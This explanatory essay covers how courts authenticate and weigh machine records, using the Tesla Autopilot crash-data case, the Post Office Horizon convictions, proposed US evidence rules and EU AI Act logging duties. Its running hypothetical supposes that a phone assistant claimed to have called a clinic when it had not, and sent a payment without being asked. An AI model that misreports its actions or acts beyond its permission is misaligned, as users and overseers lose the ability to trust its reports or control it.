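Before a court considers any record, the party offering it must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device, and the certificate normally relies on matching hashes of the copy and the original.

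Authentication doesn't establish that a log is complete. A matching hash shows that the examiner copied the phone's call log accurately, not that the log recorded every call. Furman's report also stresses that authentication has a much lower threshold than reliability, and that a certificate under Rule 902(13) does not stop the other side from arguing that the information is wrong.

A party might also claim that a recording of the assistant's call is fake. The committee has drafted a rule for this but hasn't proposed it yet. Under the draft, the challenger would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the recording. If the challenger did that, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Pointing out that fakes are easy to make would not be enough. The report cites a 2019 appeal, *United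 States v. Peterson*, in which the court approved excluding a demonstration of how to fake a text message because nothing connected it to the messages in that case.

Only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had handled a case in which a party challenged evidence as a deepfake, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*. But at the committee's October 2026 meeting, OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she didn't expect there to be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future. If she is right, and the same holds for audio, a recording of a call will be more convincing when a carrier's record shows a call of the same length at the same time.

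### The stalled rule on AI evidence

The committee has also been working on Rule 707, which covers machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Rule 702 requires experts to use sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. A party could currently avoid that test by submitting an AI program's conclusion without an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same test to the program.

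The first draft covered "machine-generated evidence", a phrase many people thought was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the phrase literally includes any computer printout. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice argued that the rule could make it harder to admit location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely accept. Others supported a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, told the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

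On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to go ahead with the rule for now. It redrafted the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence", ordinarily require an expert, and make parties give notice of such evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was at least three years from taking effect. The committee heard from experts in Boston on October 15, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

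Even if the redraft became law, it probably wouldn't cover most of the records in the clinic dispute, because neither a call log row nor the assistant's statement that it rang the clinic is an expert opinion. The rule would matter if someone gave all the records to an AI system and offered the court that system's conclusion that the assistant had invented the call.

The draft's explanatory note would have courts look at what records the AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A party who saved only the AI's conclusion, without its input or intermediate steps, would have trouble answering those questions. The court should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it.

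### When a party loses the data

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. The rule applies only if the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The judge can go further only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the information. In that case, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party.

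The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Suppose the provider deletes session transcripts after 30 days. If the patient first complains on day 40, the provider has probably done nothing wrong. If the patient's lawyer writes on day 10 and the provider still lets the transcript expire, the provider may have failed to take reasonable steps. Carelessness alone, however, would not let the judge tell the jury to presume that the transcript was damaging to the provider. The patient has the same duty, so a patient who is planning to sue should not wipe the phone.

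The rule doesn't help when a product never recorded the information, because nothing was lost. A provider could therefore be in a better legal position with a product that logs very little than with one that logs everything and then loses some of it, unless another law requires the provider to keep the log.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a car crash shows that a company can search its own records and miss data that exists. Late on April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up his phone. Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the data showing what the system had detected.

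The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains how Tesla handles crash data. After a crash, the car's computer packs the relevant data into one file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the snapshot, spreads its files across several servers, and adds identifiers for the car's computer and the trip to an index. Tesla can use the files to make a video of what the car detected.

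In this case, the records were in three places:

| Place | Contents | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot computer in the car | The snapshot | The car marked it for deletion after uploading it, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered it in 2024 |
| Tesla's servers | The snapshot, video from the front camera, diagnostic logs | Tesla handed over the video and logs but said it didn't have the snapshot |
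| Media unit behind the car's screen | More log data | Tesla handed this over after a joint inspection in October 2024 |

The parties disagreed about which of the car's two units held the snapshot. The table places it on the Autopilot computer, as Thadani and Siddiqui do in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

When the plaintiffs asked for the snapshot in 2023, Tesla searched for the two identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. The car had sent it straight after the crash, and Tesla's server had confirmed receipt. Tesla treated a missing index entry as proof that the file was never uploaded, without checking whether the index could be incomplete. An engineer on the Autopilot team later testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. That might explain why the search failed, although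 Tesla admitted that the data had been on its servers throughout.

About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took both units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after it found evidence the computer had been running. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that switching it on starts automatic processes, including software updates, which could have overwritten the car's copy of the snapshot.

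The Highway Patrol kept the units, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. That October, a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, searched a forensic copy of the data on his laptop. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. His video of the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet.

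The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by deciding the case in their favour, or at least by ruling that Autopilot was defective. They relied on the part of Rule 37 about disobeying court orders. Rule 37(e) would have fit poorly because they now had the data. Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

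The jury still heard about the missing data. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the company would never have hidden it, because it proved that McGee had time to react. Both sides used the same video, so the missing snapshot could have helped or hurt Tesla.

The jury gave its verdict on August 1, 2025, according to the law firm WSHB. It found Tesla 33% responsible, which made the company liable for $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that evidence suggesting it had hidden or lost data was prejudicial and irrelevant (Fortune, 2025). She refused, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026).

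Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending on July 9, 2026, when Washington Legal Foundation asked the court to strike out the punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

Much of this could also happen with a phone assistant. If the provider says it has no record of a call, the user should ask exactly what it searched. Searching an index for the user's account number could miss a record whose index entry is gone, as Tesla's search did. The most useful evidence about Tesla's servers came from the car, which had stored the confirmation of the transfer. The clinic's phone system and the user's phone are therefore worth examining before anyone accepts the provider's answer.

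This kind of data recovery would be much harder to repeat. Police held the car's computers for about five years, while a phone's owner keeps using it and overwriting old data. If the provider's server placed the call, the user may have no copy to recover. Few people could afford this kind of search over a missed appointment. greentheonly also says that Tesla has since restricted access so tightly that he couldn't extract the data after a similar crash today. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes a safety expert, Koopman, who advises anyone who has a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the computer. For a phone, the nearest equivalent is to have its data copied before updating it or removing any apps.

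### The Post Office Horizon cases

Unlike Benavides, which was about a missing record, the British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts trust existing computer records. Horizon, an accounting system Fujitsu supplied, reported that money was missing from many local branches, and the Post Office held the people who ran those branches responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, many based on Horizon's figures.

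Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Defendants can find this presumption hard to rebut when someone else holds the evidence. Someone who ran a village post office could see that the accounts were wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office had the error reports that might have explained why.

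In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the branch knowing. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. By then people had gone to prison, lost their homes and gone bankrupt, and some had killed themselves.

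The government opened a consultation on the presumption in January 2025, asking how criminal courts should treat evidence that software produces. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

A phone user could face the same difficulty if prosecutors accused them of fraud over a payment from their account that they say the assistant sent without being asked. If the bank's log attributes the payment to the user, the presumption favours the log. The evidence that might show otherwise is in the assistant's session transcript, which the provider may control. The finding about Fujitsu's remote access is also relevant, because the accounts could contain changes that the person responsible for them had not made.

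The presumption is less useful for interpreting a missing entry. An Android call log that doesn't list a call from the provider's server is working as Google designed it. Even if a court presumes the phone worked correctly, someone still has to establish which calls the log was designed to record.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Courts can use only the records that exist, so regulators have begun to require some of them in advance. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems:

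| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | It must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally | It must keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |

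Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly states what the logs are for and lets the provider choose the fields. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and check how it is operating. The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometrics, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A high-risk assistant could therefore comply without keeping a separate entry for every call or message.

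These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. That year's Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as certain medical devices and machines.

Most phone assistants fall outside the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules for high-risk systems because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. The listed uses include selecting job applicants, assessing loan applicants, and deciding who gets public benefits. Calling a clinic to move an appointment isn't on the list, even though a mistake could harm the patient. The Act does require providers to design assistants so that people know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. The receptionist should therefore learn that a machine is calling, but the Act doesn't require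 anyone to keep a record of the call.

If an employer used an assistant to rank job applications, both the employer and the provider could have logging duties. A private individual would not have these duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

Exempting ordinary assistants from the logging requirement can be justified, because six months of logs on everyone's errands would be a serious privacy risk and most of those errands are trivial. But the classification doesn't depend on the size of the possible loss. An assistant that can send payments from its owner's bank account could do far more damage than one that sorts applications for a summer job, yet only the second would have to keep a log.

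### Automated driving and the record of who was in control

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's constant attention. Countries that apply it require these cars to carry a data recorder for automated driving. The recorder stores a timestamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and whenever the driver overrides it.

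An investigator can use these entries to tell whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment. The regulation also requires that the data be protected against tampering and deletion and remain retrievable after a crash of a specified severity. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first.

The requirement did not apply to McGee's car because the United States doesn't apply the UN regulation and Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, meaning the driver remains responsible for the car while it is on.

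A phone could keep the same kind of record for an assistant. For a call through Google's Call for Me, it would record when the assistant started the call and, if the user took over, when that happened. Each entry would need only a time, the assistant's name and a reference to the call, so the phone would not have to store any of the conversation. If the call log showed a seven-minute call to the clinic at 10:02, and these entries showed that the patient took over after two minutes, the patient could no longer blame the assistant for what was said in the last five.

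Control is harder to define on a phone than in a car, where either the driver or the system is steering. A user might choose the clinic, let the assistant dial, and approve the new time by tapping a button. A record that showed only whether the user or the assistant was in control would miss that approval, so a phone version would need to record approvals as well as handovers, as Anthropic's event stream for Cowork already does.
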